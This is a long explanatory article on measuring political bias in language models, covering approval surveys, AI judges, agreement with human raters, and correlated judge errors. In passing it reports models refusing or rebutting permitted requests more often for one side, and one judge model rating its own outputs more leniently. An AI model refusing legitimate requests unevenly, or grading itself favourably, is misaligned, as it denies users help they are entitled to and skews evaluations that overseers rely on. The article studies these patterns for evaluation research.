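Suppose a tester has three answers to a question about raising the minimum wage and asks 100 supporters and 100 opponents about each answer. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Answer A has the highest total approval, but B is the most neutral because both sides approve of it equally. Both sides also approve of C equally, but at a lower rate than B, so C isn't on the frontier. The rule chooses B regardless of the sizes of the two sides. If supporters made up 80% of the population, 84% of people would approve of A and 70% would approve of B, but the rule would still choose B.

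With only a few answers to choose from, the rule can sacrifice much of one side's score for a small gain in the other's. If one draft gets 90 and 65 and another gets 64 and 66, both are on the frontier, and the rule picks the second because its gap is smaller. That lowers one side's score by 26 points and raises the other's by one. A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores would choose the first draft, which seems better. Stray and colleagues point out that the two rules agree if answers can vary smoothly, and found little difference between them in their own data.

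### What 7,434 people approved of

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 US issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They took 200 questions that ranged from neutral to highly charged, nearly all from Reddit posts, and collected eight answers to each, with a target of 150 words per answer. Five models each gave their default answer. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one from each side's perspective, and a balanced answer that condensed those two into paragraphs of equal length.

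Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers grouped people by their position on the issue rather than by party, which was sensible because most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. The scores below are averaged over all the issues and run from 0 (strong disagreement with "I approve of this AI response") to 1 (strong agreement).

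| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, people's approval of it was only about 0.06 lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side. The difference was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservative approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. GPT-5.4's default answers had the largest gap of the five models, but the gap nearly closed when the researchers had the model argue each side first and then combine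 the two arguments according to a detailed plan.

Participants also rated how fair each answer was, and they gave an answer that argued only for their own side about the same score as the balanced one. Asking only one side whether an answer is fair is therefore a poor test of neutrality, so the definition needs to require approval from both sides.

Each answer got about 19 ratings from both sides combined, so the experiment is better at comparing types of answer than at judging single answers. The length limit may also matter, since a short answer has less room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test, scored by AI judges, in which Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 38% of its answers under a 30-word limit and some style rules. Without the word limit, the figure was 16.7%.

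### Perceived slant in 24 models

Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford had already used people as judges in a larger study. They measured perceived slant, meaning whether readers think an answer favours one political side, and which side. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They made 180,126 assessments, or 18 each.

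The researchers asked which answer in each pair was more biased, or whether both or neither were biased, and then in which direction the bias leaned. Grimmer explained the questions in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The "neither" option can identify answers that seem neutral, which a ranking alone can't do.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and that on 18 of the 30 questions they saw nearly all the answers that way. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, while Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. People saw OpenAI's o3 as leaning left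 on 27 topics and neither way on three. They saw an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as leaning left on six, right on three and neither way on 21.

On the death penalty, for example, a model from Alibaba said that the United States should abolish it because an execution leaves no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and people saw it as left-leaning. They saw Gemini's answer as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

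When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant, especially Republicans, and rated the answers as better. Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they saw no slant in them. That is encouraging, but the same people rated both slant and quality, and someone who dislikes an answer for another reason may be quicker to call it biased.

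### Five pictures of Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's company, promotes its Grok models as unbiased. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that people saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning of the eight companies'. In a later run, which covered the major models available by late summer 2025, people saw Grok as the most left-leaning of all. AI judges have given quite different results.

| Model | What the test measured | Who judged | Result |
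|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's models, by May 2025 | Slant in answers on 30 topics | People | Second most left-leaning company |
| Grok, late summer 2025 | Slant in answers on contested topics | People | Most left-leaning major model |
| Grok 4, in Anthropic's test | Equal help with opposing requests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% even-handed |
| Grok, in PoliticsBench | Values in role-played dilemmas | Three AI judges | −8, slightly right |
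| Grok 4.1 | Approval from each side | People | 0.60 conservative, 0.61 liberal |

These results can all be right. A model can say that the death penalty should be abolished when someone asks its view, and still write equally good essays for and against it on request. Anthropic told its judge to ignore whether the model seemed to agree with what it wrote, so the judge wouldn't have counted the model's stated view as slanted. Anthropic also ran Grok 4 with a system prompt.

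Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* used political quizzes rather than judges to test seven chatbots, and only Grok changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. A claim about Grok's bias therefore needs to include the version, date and task. A tester would have to have AI judges and people rate the same answers to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the judges.

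Grok 4.1's approval was nearly equal on both sides because liberals liked its answers less than those of the other models, while conservatives liked them about as much. Claude's default answers had a bigger gap but scored higher with both sides. Grok's average also combines gaps in opposite directions: the liberal side liked its answers more on abortion and universal basic income, and the conservative side liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Grok reached the Pareto frontier on only one issue in 20.

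### When readers are biased, or wrong

People with strong views tend to see neutral coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. The slant people see could therefore come from their own views rather than from the model's answers. Republicans did see more left-wing slant than Democrats, so a survey's average depends partly on who takes it. But Democrats also saw a slant towards their own side in seven companies' models, which the effect can't explain. This is the study's best evidence that people were reacting to something in the answers.

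Maximum equal approval works well when the hostile media effect is equally strong on both sides, because both scores fall together. If one side distrusts AI more, the rule will favour answers that lean towards that side, because they win back its approval. This doesn't seem to be a large problem in the US data, where both sides gave the balanced answers almost the same scores. It could become one if developers trained models on such scores, because organised groups could then shift answers towards their own views by disapproving of everything.

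A vague answer might also win equal approval by giving nobody anything to object to. The requirement to be on the frontier is meant to prevent this, because a vague answer loses if a more substantial one pleases both sides more. It is less certain that people do prefer substance. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, the neutral answers that people liked more also used words such as "complex" and "careful" more often. Of the answers they liked in Stray and colleagues' study, people praised 72% of the balanced ones and 82% of the default ones for clarity. Adding a deliberately empty answer to the eight would have tested the objection directly.

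A more serious difficulty is that equal approval can conflict with accuracy. In February 2024, Gemini didn't answer when asked whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had harmed society more, and Hall uses this to argue that a model should take a position when the evidence is overwhelming. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values for this reason. They also expect equal approval to favour accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They haven't tested that, and it fails in at least two cases. If both sides believe a falsehood, neither will object to it, and if one side rejects a true statement, that side's approval will fall. Equal approval therefore needs a separate check of the facts.

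Someone also has to decide which views count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing a fixed number of positions, k, so that any group of people with similar views that makes up at least 1/k of the population has a position that represents it. With five positions, a view needs the support of a fifth of the population to be sure of a place. This method represents people rather than ideas, so it can leave out a good argument that has few supporters.

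Some critics object to equal treatment itself because it can preserve the status quo when one side has much more power. Stray and colleagues reply that the rule already gives a minority as much weight as a majority, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that full neutrality is neither attainable nor always desirable. It proposes approximating neutrality, which can be done to different degrees. Approval scores suit that aim because they show how far an answer falls short and with whom.

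### Cost, countries and changing views

Hall said in 2025 that surveys on the scale of his were too expensive to run regularly, but smaller ones need not be. Stray and colleagues paid participants $2.25 each, later raising this to $3 to find enough conservatives, for a total of at most about $22,300 before recruitment fees. At the higher rate, testing one new model on all 200 questions, with the same 19 ratings per answer, would take about 930 people and cost about $2,800. The liberal and moderate places filled within days. A developer could afford a survey of this size for each major release, but it would be too slow for testing every small change.

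Both studies surveyed only Americans. The definition can apply anywhere, but the issues, sides and surveys have to be local. For example, an answer on health insurance that satisfies both sides in Ohio may look strange to both sides in France.

Views also change within a country. The LessWrong post points out that Republicans have adopted positions that were recently outside the mainstream, so a model that keeps giving the same answers can start to look more left-wing. On a relational definition, that shift is correct, because the neutral answer depends on people's current views. But it makes scores from different years hard to compare. Asking new participants to rate some old answers would show how much of a change in scores came from the public and how much from the model.

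Hall suggests surveying small groups from time to time and training AI on their responses. Stray and colleagues propose a similar method, in which researchers check simulated respondents against real survey results. AI would still do most of the reading, but it would predict how each side would rate an answer, and testers could check those predictions against people's ratings. Hall thought in 2025 that AI couldn't yet make these predictions accurately. Fu and colleagues also warn that their panel of AI judges can differ substantially from people on individual answers.

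## How far a bias score depends on the judge that gives it

Surveys are too slow to repeat after every change to a model, so most bias tests will keep using AI judges. A tester can check how much a score depends on the judge by having another judge grade the same answers and people grade some of them. Several studies have done one or both, and the agreement they report ranges from almost none to nearly as high as that between two people.

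### Three judges on 2,419 mirrored pairs

The most detailed comparison of judges on political text comes from Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*. They had eleven models write for and against 14 topics, such as immigration and public transport, in 16 languages. Their main finding, which doesn't rely on an AI judge, is that the language of a prompt shifts a model's neutral writing more than the choice of model does. But they also tested whether each model helped both sides equally, which required a judge to apply a version of Anthropic's rubric.

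Three AI judges, Cohere's Command-A, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, each graded one mirrored pair for every combination of model, language and topic. All three returned usable grades on 2,419 pairs. Gemini rated 85.9% of these pairs even-handed and GPT rated 97.2% so, with Command-A in between. Gemini therefore found about five times as many uneven pairs as GPT.

The judges also scored each answer from 1 to 5 for refusal and for hedging, which means weakening an argument with caveats and counterarguments.

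| Judges | Even-handedness (kappa) | Refusal (correlation) | Hedging (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A and Gemini | 0.20 | −0.35 | 0.65 |
| Command-A and GPT | 0.61 | −0.49 | 0.61 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The negative correlations arose because Command-A read the refusal scale backwards. On that scale, 1 means the model did what the user asked and 5 means it declined and offered nothing else. Command-A tended to give high scores where the other judges gave low ones. A tester who used only Command-A could have reported the least willing models as the most willing, and couldn't have detected the mistake from those scores alone. Command-A's hedging scores were in line with the other judges' scores, so it could evidently read the answers and apply at least one five-point scale.

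The kappa of 0.28 between Gemini and GPT looks poor, but it could hardly have been higher. Two judges can't reach a high kappa if one flags five times as many pairs as the other. Even if Gemini had flagged every pair that GPT flagged, kappa would have been only 0.30. The published rates and kappa imply roughly these counts:

| | Gemini: even-handed | Gemini: uneven |
|---|---|---|
| GPT: even-handed | 2,074 | 277 |
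| GPT: uneven | 4 | 64 |

So the two judges weren't finding different faults. GPT found about a fifth of the pairs that Gemini flagged, and very little else.

### Does any text count as help?

In 258 of the disputed pairs, Gemini judged that the model had helped the supporting side more, while GPT found no difference. These pairs covered 111 of the 224 combinations of language and topic, so the disagreement wasn't limited to one awkward topic or one badly translated prompt.

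Amayuelas and colleagues picked 12 disputed cases, each from a different combination, and checked them against the rubric by hand. Gemini's verdict fitted the rubric better in 11. In those cases the model had written something for the opposing side, but not what the prompt requested. Some answers switched to a different question or gave a balanced overview instead of an argument. Others listed the requested arguments but rebutted each one, or presented them as distortions or stereotypes. Some were only planning notes, with no argument.

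GPT passed these pairs because both answers contained substantial text. Suppose one user asks for an editorial in favour of a migration policy and gets it, while another asks for an editorial against the policy and gets six paragraphs on why its critics are wrong. GPT would tend to count both answers as helpful. GPT-5 similarly passed Llama 4's polite non-answers in Anthropic's test.

This reading comes partly from the rubric's wording. The judge is told that the content of the two answers may differ and is then asked to consider evidence and persuasiveness, but the options mention only whether the model gave "the same response type". A judge that relies on the options will be more lenient than one that relies on the criteria. However, an editorial against the position the model was asked to defend doesn't comply with the request on either reading, so Gemini's interpretation seems better.

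Twelve cases are enough to show that GPT's figure is too low, but too few to establish the correct one. If the 12 were a random sample, Gemini could have been right in anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100% of the disputes. Adding the pairs that both judges flagged puts the share of uneven pairs between about 9% and 13%, still far above GPT's 2.8%. The researchers did the check themselves. They chose only cases that Gemini had flagged and GPT had passed, so the check gives no information about uneven pairs that both judges missed.

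### Judges grading their own answers

All three judges were also among the eleven graded models. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the share of its own pairs that each judge called even-handed with the average share that the other two judges gave the same pairs. Command-A's share for itself was 12.9 percentage points higher than the other judges' average. GPT's was 0.23 points higher and Gemini's was 0.45 points lower, both too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers rejected Command-A because of this gap and its reversed refusal scale. They rejected GPT because it missed uneven pairs, and used Gemini for the full test of 12,318 pairs.

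Some of the 12.9 points may come from Command-A being a lenient judge in general. Its judgments agreed much better with GPT's than with Gemini's, which suggests that it was lenient with every model. In the full test, Gemini passed 78% of Command-A's pairs. If Gemini also passed 78% in the comparison of judges, and GPT passed 96%, their average would be 87%. A judge exactly as lenient as GPT would then appear 9 points too generous to Command-A, even if it favoured no model. A better measure would subtract the judge's generosity towards the other ten models.

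In the full test, 99.6% of Gemini's own pairs passed, and in the comparison of judges, the other two judges passed slightly more of them than Gemini did. This is good evidence that Gemini's answers were even-handed under this rubric. It is weak evidence that Gemini judges itself impartially, because there were almost no failures to overlook, so Gemini had little room to inflate its score even if it tended to.

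### What survived the change of judge

Amayuelas and colleagues report that the worst topics, and the side that got less help, were the same whichever judge graded the pairs. With Gemini as the judge, 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. All eleven models did worse on those three topics. When a pair was uneven, the side supporting the position in the prompt got the better answer 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. The supporting side might favour gender policies, migration, environmental policies or defence operations, so it isn't always the left-wing side.

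GPT's results only weakly confirm the list of topics, because it flagged about 68 pairs, or roughly five per topic. The direction of the bias has better support, including from a method that needs no AI judge. The researchers searched all the answers for typical refusal phrases and checked each match by hand. Models refused opposing requests 2.86 times as often as supporting ones, although three models accounted for most of the difference. Gemini scored each answer separately for hedging, and its scores were also higher on the opposing side in every language.

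The size of the imbalance is less certain than its direction. In the published prompt, the supporting request is always dialogue A and the opposing one is always dialogue B, so position bias could account for some of the 11.5.

The overall level of bias depended on the choice of judge. Whether 3% or 14% of answers are uneven makes a big difference to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Abboud and colleagues found something similar when they tested how models treat countries. A second judge produced almost the same ranking but gave higher scores throughout. Percentages from different bias tests therefore can't be compared. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81% in *Clash of Languages*, while two other Claude models scored 94% and 95% in Anthropic's test, but the prompts, languages and judges all differed, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

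### Why human agreement varies so much

Amayuelas and colleagues had no independent people grade the pairs, which they name as the natural next step. Four other bias studies did compare AI judges with people:

- Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner (2025), in *CoBia*, had judges and people decide whether models had gone along with biased claims about social groups.
- Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, had a judge label refusals and stereotypes in answers involving caste, race, religion and other identities.
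- Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), in *AccessEval*, compared answers to the same question with and without a mention of disability.
- Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, compared the advice that models gave to users of different sexes, races and religions.

| Study | What people rated | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
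|---|---|---|---|
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | Is the answer biased? | Kappa 0.54 to 0.55 | Kappa 0.10 for one judge |
| Panda and colleagues | How good is the answer, from 1 to 10? | Kappa 0.76 | Rank correlation 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Kumar and colleagues | What type of response is it, and is there a stereotype? | Kappa 0.87 | Kappa 0.84 for type, 0.79 for stereotype |
| Staab and colleagues | How different are the answers, from 1 to 5? | Typical spread of 0.8 points | Similar spread, with people's scores less extreme |

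These figures can't be used to rank the judges, because the studies set people and judges very different tasks. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as their judge, the same model that missed most of the uneven pairs in *Clash of Languages*. In *Clash of Languages*, it had to compare two essays. In Kumar and colleagues' study, many of the questions were more concrete, such as whether a model had refused, or which of two people it had assigned to the lower-status job. Agreement on stereotypes was highest for those job assignments, at 0.82, and lowest for longer pieces of writing, at 0.76. Both raters were also co-authors and knew the categories well. Outsiders would probably have agreed less, both with each other and with the judge.

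The judge with a kappa of 0.10 was Granite Guardian, an IBM model built to detect risky content. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it was trained on shorter texts. Many of the answers they tested were long, and some stated a prejudice and then rejected it, or rejected one and then stated it.

The same study shows how much a judge's verdict depends on the question it is asked. The other two judges were both Llama 3.3 70B, given different prompts. One was asked whether an answer agreed with a biased opinion, and the other whether the answer logically supported or contradicted it. They disagreed on some answers that contained offensive language but no prejudice against the group in question, which the first judge tended to flag and the second tended to pass. In these disputes, the majority of four human raters sided with the second judge 83% of the time. Changing the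 question therefore corrected an error that a tester might have blamed on the model.

The high correlations in *AccessEval* are between people's and judges' ratings of how relevant, complete, accurate and clear each answer was, not how biased it was. Panda and colleagues then measured bias as the share of pairs in which the answer to the question about disability scored at least 5% lower than the answer to the neutral one. If the neutral answer scores 8, a drop of 0.4 points is enough. A judge can rank answers much as people do and still be unreliable about differences that small.

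The count can also be above zero without any bias. If a judge gave every answer a 7 or an 8 at random, the second answer in a pair would score lower a quarter of the time. The published shares run from 23% to 57%, so the lowest could be mostly noise. Panda and colleagues found a statistically significant average drop for all 21 models, which is better evidence of bias than the share of pairs. The share also depends heavily on the cut-off. In one check, raising the cut-off from 5% to 10% reduced the share from 58% to 30%.

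In Staab and colleagues' study, answers often ran to a page and each comparison involved several of them, so people read summaries of about six bullet points, written by GPT-5.2. The judge, GPT-5-mini, read the full answers. The summaries left out some differences in tone. They may also have pointed people towards bias, because GPT-5.2 was instructed to watch for unequal treatment before writing them.

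People gave higher bias scores than the judge to answers the judge scored low, and somewhat lower scores to answers it scored high. Some of this would happen even with the full texts, because the researchers chose answers partly by the judge's score, and some of its most extreme scores are bound to be errors. New raters won't repeat those errors exactly, so their scores will on average be closer to the middle. Careless rating has the same effect, so human ratings also need checking before they can serve as a standard. One question showed two identical summaries, and 26 of the 75 participants reported a difference between them. The researchers excluded those 26 and two others who gave nearly the same score throughout.

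### What an agreement figure can hide

Most answers in a bias test are unbiased, which distorts every common measure of agreement, raw agreement most of all. In *Clash of Languages*, Gemini and GPT agreed on about 88% of pairs, but a judge that called every pair even-handed would have agreed with Gemini on 86%. In *CoBia*, Granite Guardian agreed with the two Llama prompts on 67% and 70% of answers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16 and 0.13.

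Kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond chance, but it doesn't show why they disagree. A value of 0.28 could mean that the judges flag mostly different pairs, or that one flags only a small part of what the other flags. In the second case the judges differ in strictness, which a tester can settle by clarifying the rubric. In the first, at least one judge is making mistakes that a clearer rubric may not fix. Publishing the four counts behind the kappa (pairs flagged by both judges, by only the first, by only the second and by neither) would let readers see which case applies.

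As in Anthropic's comparison of judges, correlation does not reflect the overall level of the scores, and a few answers that every rater marks as very bad can raise it.

Some researchers deliberately include more biased answers in the sample that people check, as Staab and colleagues did. This gives the judge more bias to find, but it makes false alarms look like a smaller share of flags than they will be in use. Suppose a judge catches 90% of biased answers and wrongly flags 5% of fair ones. If half the answers are biased, 95% of the judge's flags are right. If only 2% are biased, as might be true of a well-behaved model, 27% of the same judge's flags are right.

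### Apologies, order and the direction of the scale

A judge's ratings can also match people's for the wrong reason. If most of the safe answers in a sample begin with an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will often match people's ratings. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested eleven judges for this, most of them from 2024. They put "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of an answer, left the rest unchanged, and had each judge choose the safer version. The two versions were equally safe, because the full answer still followed the apology.

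When the judges compared two versions of the same answer, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the one with an apology by 97 percentage points (wins minus losses) and GPT-4o preferred it by 83, while Command R preferred the one without an apology by 49. The effects were smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models, which is closer to normal use. Adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and changing the order of the answers changed it by up to 29. An invented source lowered the win rate by up to 8 points, and longer wording had little effect.

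Judges that agreed more with people weren't reliably harder to mislead. Overall agreement with people ranged from 62% to 71% and was generally higher for larger models. But GPT-4 Turbo, a large model, was most affected by apologies. It also changed 5.7% of its verdicts when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated the test with the same settings, although the win rates of the models being judged moved by only half a point.

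Panels reduced these effects without removing them. The researchers tried a panel of the larger model from each of five developers, a panel of the smaller ones, and a panel of three models chosen for accuracy and opposite weaknesses. The panel of three, made up of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, was the most robust, but apologies and answer order still affected its majority vote. The individual results suggest this was because two of the three strongly preferred the version with the apology and two preferred whichever answer came first, so in each case they could outvote the third. Opposite biases cancel in a majority vote only if neither side has a majority, which is hard to arrange with three judges and several biases.

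These judges are old and were assessing safety rather than political bias, so the effect sizes don't carry over to current tests, but the method does. A tester can take a mirrored pair of answers that the judge considers even-handed, add an apology to one without otherwise changing it, and see whether the verdict changes.

The numbering of the scale affects current judges too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, gave seven judges the same rubric twice, once with 5 as the best score and once with 1 as the best. They converted each reversed score back with

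converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score,

so on a five-point scale a 1 becomes a 5. A judge that follows the descriptions should end up with the same score either way. Judges also vary when nothing changes, so the researchers repeated the original version and measured

effect of reversal = agreement between two identical runs − agreement after reversal.

Reversing the scale reduced agreement in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and in 30 of them by more than the researchers' margin of two percentage points. On news summaries, 80.8% of Gemma-4-31B's scores and 81.9% of GPT-5.4's were unchanged after the reversal. In a control run under identical conditions, Gemma repeated 97.7% of its scores and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%, so the reversal itself lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and only about 4 for GPT-5.4. Larger models weren't always less sensitive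 to the reversal. A 122-billion-parameter Qwen model was more sensitive than a 27-billion-parameter one on four of the five benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues tested general quality scores rather than bias scores, but bias tests may be especially vulnerable to this problem. A high number is good on most quality scales, but on many bias scales it means more bias or more refusal. Command-A's trouble with the refusal scale could be an extreme case of a judge following the usual meaning of the numbers instead of the instructions.

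The researchers suggest scoring with the scale in both directions and averaging the results, which didn't make the scores agree less with people's. But a tester should look at the two scores before averaging them. If a judge ignores the descriptions and answers 4 both times, the second 4 converts to a 2 and the average is 3. If it answers 5 both times, the average is also 3. The averages would look like plausible, moderate scores even though the judge had completely misread the scale.

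### Checks before and after the full test

The simplest check is to give the judge some answers whose scores are already known. One answer that plainly does what the user asked and one that plainly refuses would have been enough to raise suspicion about Command-A. Political tests also need balanced answers, such as the one in PoliticsBench that the judges placed left of centre, and pairs in which one side gets a long text that doesn't do the task. If the judge gives those pairs a passing score, the tester can fix the rubric before grading thousands of answers.

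The tester can swap the order of the outputs in a sample of pairs, add an apology to one output in each pair, and reverse the rating scale. Each test needs a control run with nothing changed. A second judge from another developer should grade the same sample, and a person should read the disputed pairs.

People should also read some of the pairs on which nobody raised an objection, which the hand check in *Clash of Languages* left out. Suppose people read 50 of the 341 pairs that Gemini flagged and 50 of the 2,078 that it passed. They confirm 45 of the flagged pairs and find 2 uneven ones among those it passed. The estimate for all 2,419 pairs is then

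(341 × 45/50) + (2,078 × 2/50) = 307 + 83 = 390 uneven pairs, or 16%.

The two missed pairs add a lot to the total because each stands for about 42 pairs that nobody read. The estimate is also uncertain, because with 2 misses out of 50, the true share of missed pairs could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, which puts the overall figure between roughly 13% and 24%. If people can read more pairs, most of the extra ones should be pairs that the judge passed.

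## Whether judges from different developers make different mistakes

Testers add judges from other companies hoping that when one judge is wrong, the others will be right. Voting and averaging remove only the mistakes that judges don't share. If Claude, GPT and Gemini all pass the same uneven pair of essays, a panel of the three gives the same wrong verdict as any one of them, at about three times the cost.

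### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem. If voters choose between two verdicts, each is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, then a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching 100%. When each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 98.0% of the time.

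The theorem also implies that majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a larger panel does even worse. This is why, when each judge misses most uneven pairs, a majority vote catches even fewer of them than a single judge would.

Whether judges err independently matters as much as how accurate they are. If three judges are each right 80% of the time but always err on the same items, their majority vote is also right 80% of the time, and adding more judges that err on those same items doesn't improve it.

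### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

Real judges fall between these extremes. To measure where, a tester needs items with known answers. The tester gives each judge a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, then correlates the two judges' lists. The resulting error correlation, r, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items.

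In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an average correlation (r) of 0.391 between the errors of nine models. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of items. With r at 0.391, both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.391 × 0.16 = 10.3%, so when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about half the time.

The effective number of votes turns r into a panel size:

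effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) r),

where k is the number of judges. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling, a field with a similar problem: ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do. If each judge's error has variance v, the average error of k judges has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The average error of n independent judges has variance v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

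With r at 0.391, three judges count as 1.68 independent votes, five as 1.95 and nine as 2.18. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The formula describes averages, and predicting a majority vote takes a further assumption about how the shared mistakes are spread. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses a model in which each item has its own difficulty, which is the same for every judge. For judges that are right 80% of the time, that model gives these results:

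| Number of judges | Majority right, r = 0 | Majority right, r = 0.391 | Majority right, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 82.6% | 80% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 84.2% | 80% |

So nine judges with this error correlation do worse than three independent ones.

The statistical model fits real votes well. The researchers formed juries by asking one AI model the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. On two sets of paired answers, predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points, while predictions corrected for correlation were off by less than 1. Some of that close fit is due to the researchers estimating the correlation from the same votes. Repeated answers from one Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, so the extra votes added almost no information. The correlation for the MiniMax models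 was 0.66 to 0.71.

Asking the smallest Qwen3 model five times instead of once raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. This is weaker evidence of correlated errors than it seems, because voting shouldn't help a judge that is right less than half the time on a two-way choice. Juries that mixed developers were also less accurate than they would be if their judges made independent errors, which is more relevant to a tester choosing a panel.

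### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli, a researcher at Apple, tested nine models from seven families as judges: two from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the three datasets for this task had 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and the most common label counted as the right answer. A fourth test, RewardBench, asked the judges to choose the better of two chatbot answers.

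To predict how independent judges would perform, Kohli measured how often each judge mistook each label for each of the others, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. Kohli then simulated the nine judges voting independently with those error rates.

| Dataset | Panel | Best single judge | Predicted if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
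| SNLI (inference) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench (choosing an answer) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness left the effective number of votes on MNLI at about 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

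All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong. If a tester had people check only the disputed items, they would read 681 items and still leave about 29 errors undiscovered among the items on which the judges agreed.

People's mistakes overlapped less than the models' did. Kohli drew ten human labels for each item and calculated that they were equivalent to 5.79 votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the right answer was defined as the one most people had chosen. It also treats the labels as independent draws, so it would miss habits shared by a particular group of ten people. Still, the difference between people and models is large.

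### Shared mistakes or shared readings

Some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but an average of 35% of the human annotators had given the same answer as the panel. On 22 of those items, fewer than half the annotators agreed on any one label. If a sentence has two fair readings and all nine models choose the less popular one, the calculation counts nine errors.

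Ambiguity can't explain the whole shortfall. Kohli's prediction already allowed for how much people disagreed, and this disagreement accounted for only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.67 independent votes.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measures how closely a panel's votes match the split in human answers, so a minority answer doesn't always count as wrong. If 60% of people say one sentence follows from another, 10% say it contradicts it and 30% say it does neither, a panel does well when its votes split in about the same proportions. On the same three inference datasets, 32 models from ten companies, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, matched the human split as closely as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would. By Kohli's measure,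 the 32 models were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes, so newer models and a panel more than three times the size didn't improve on Kohli's result.

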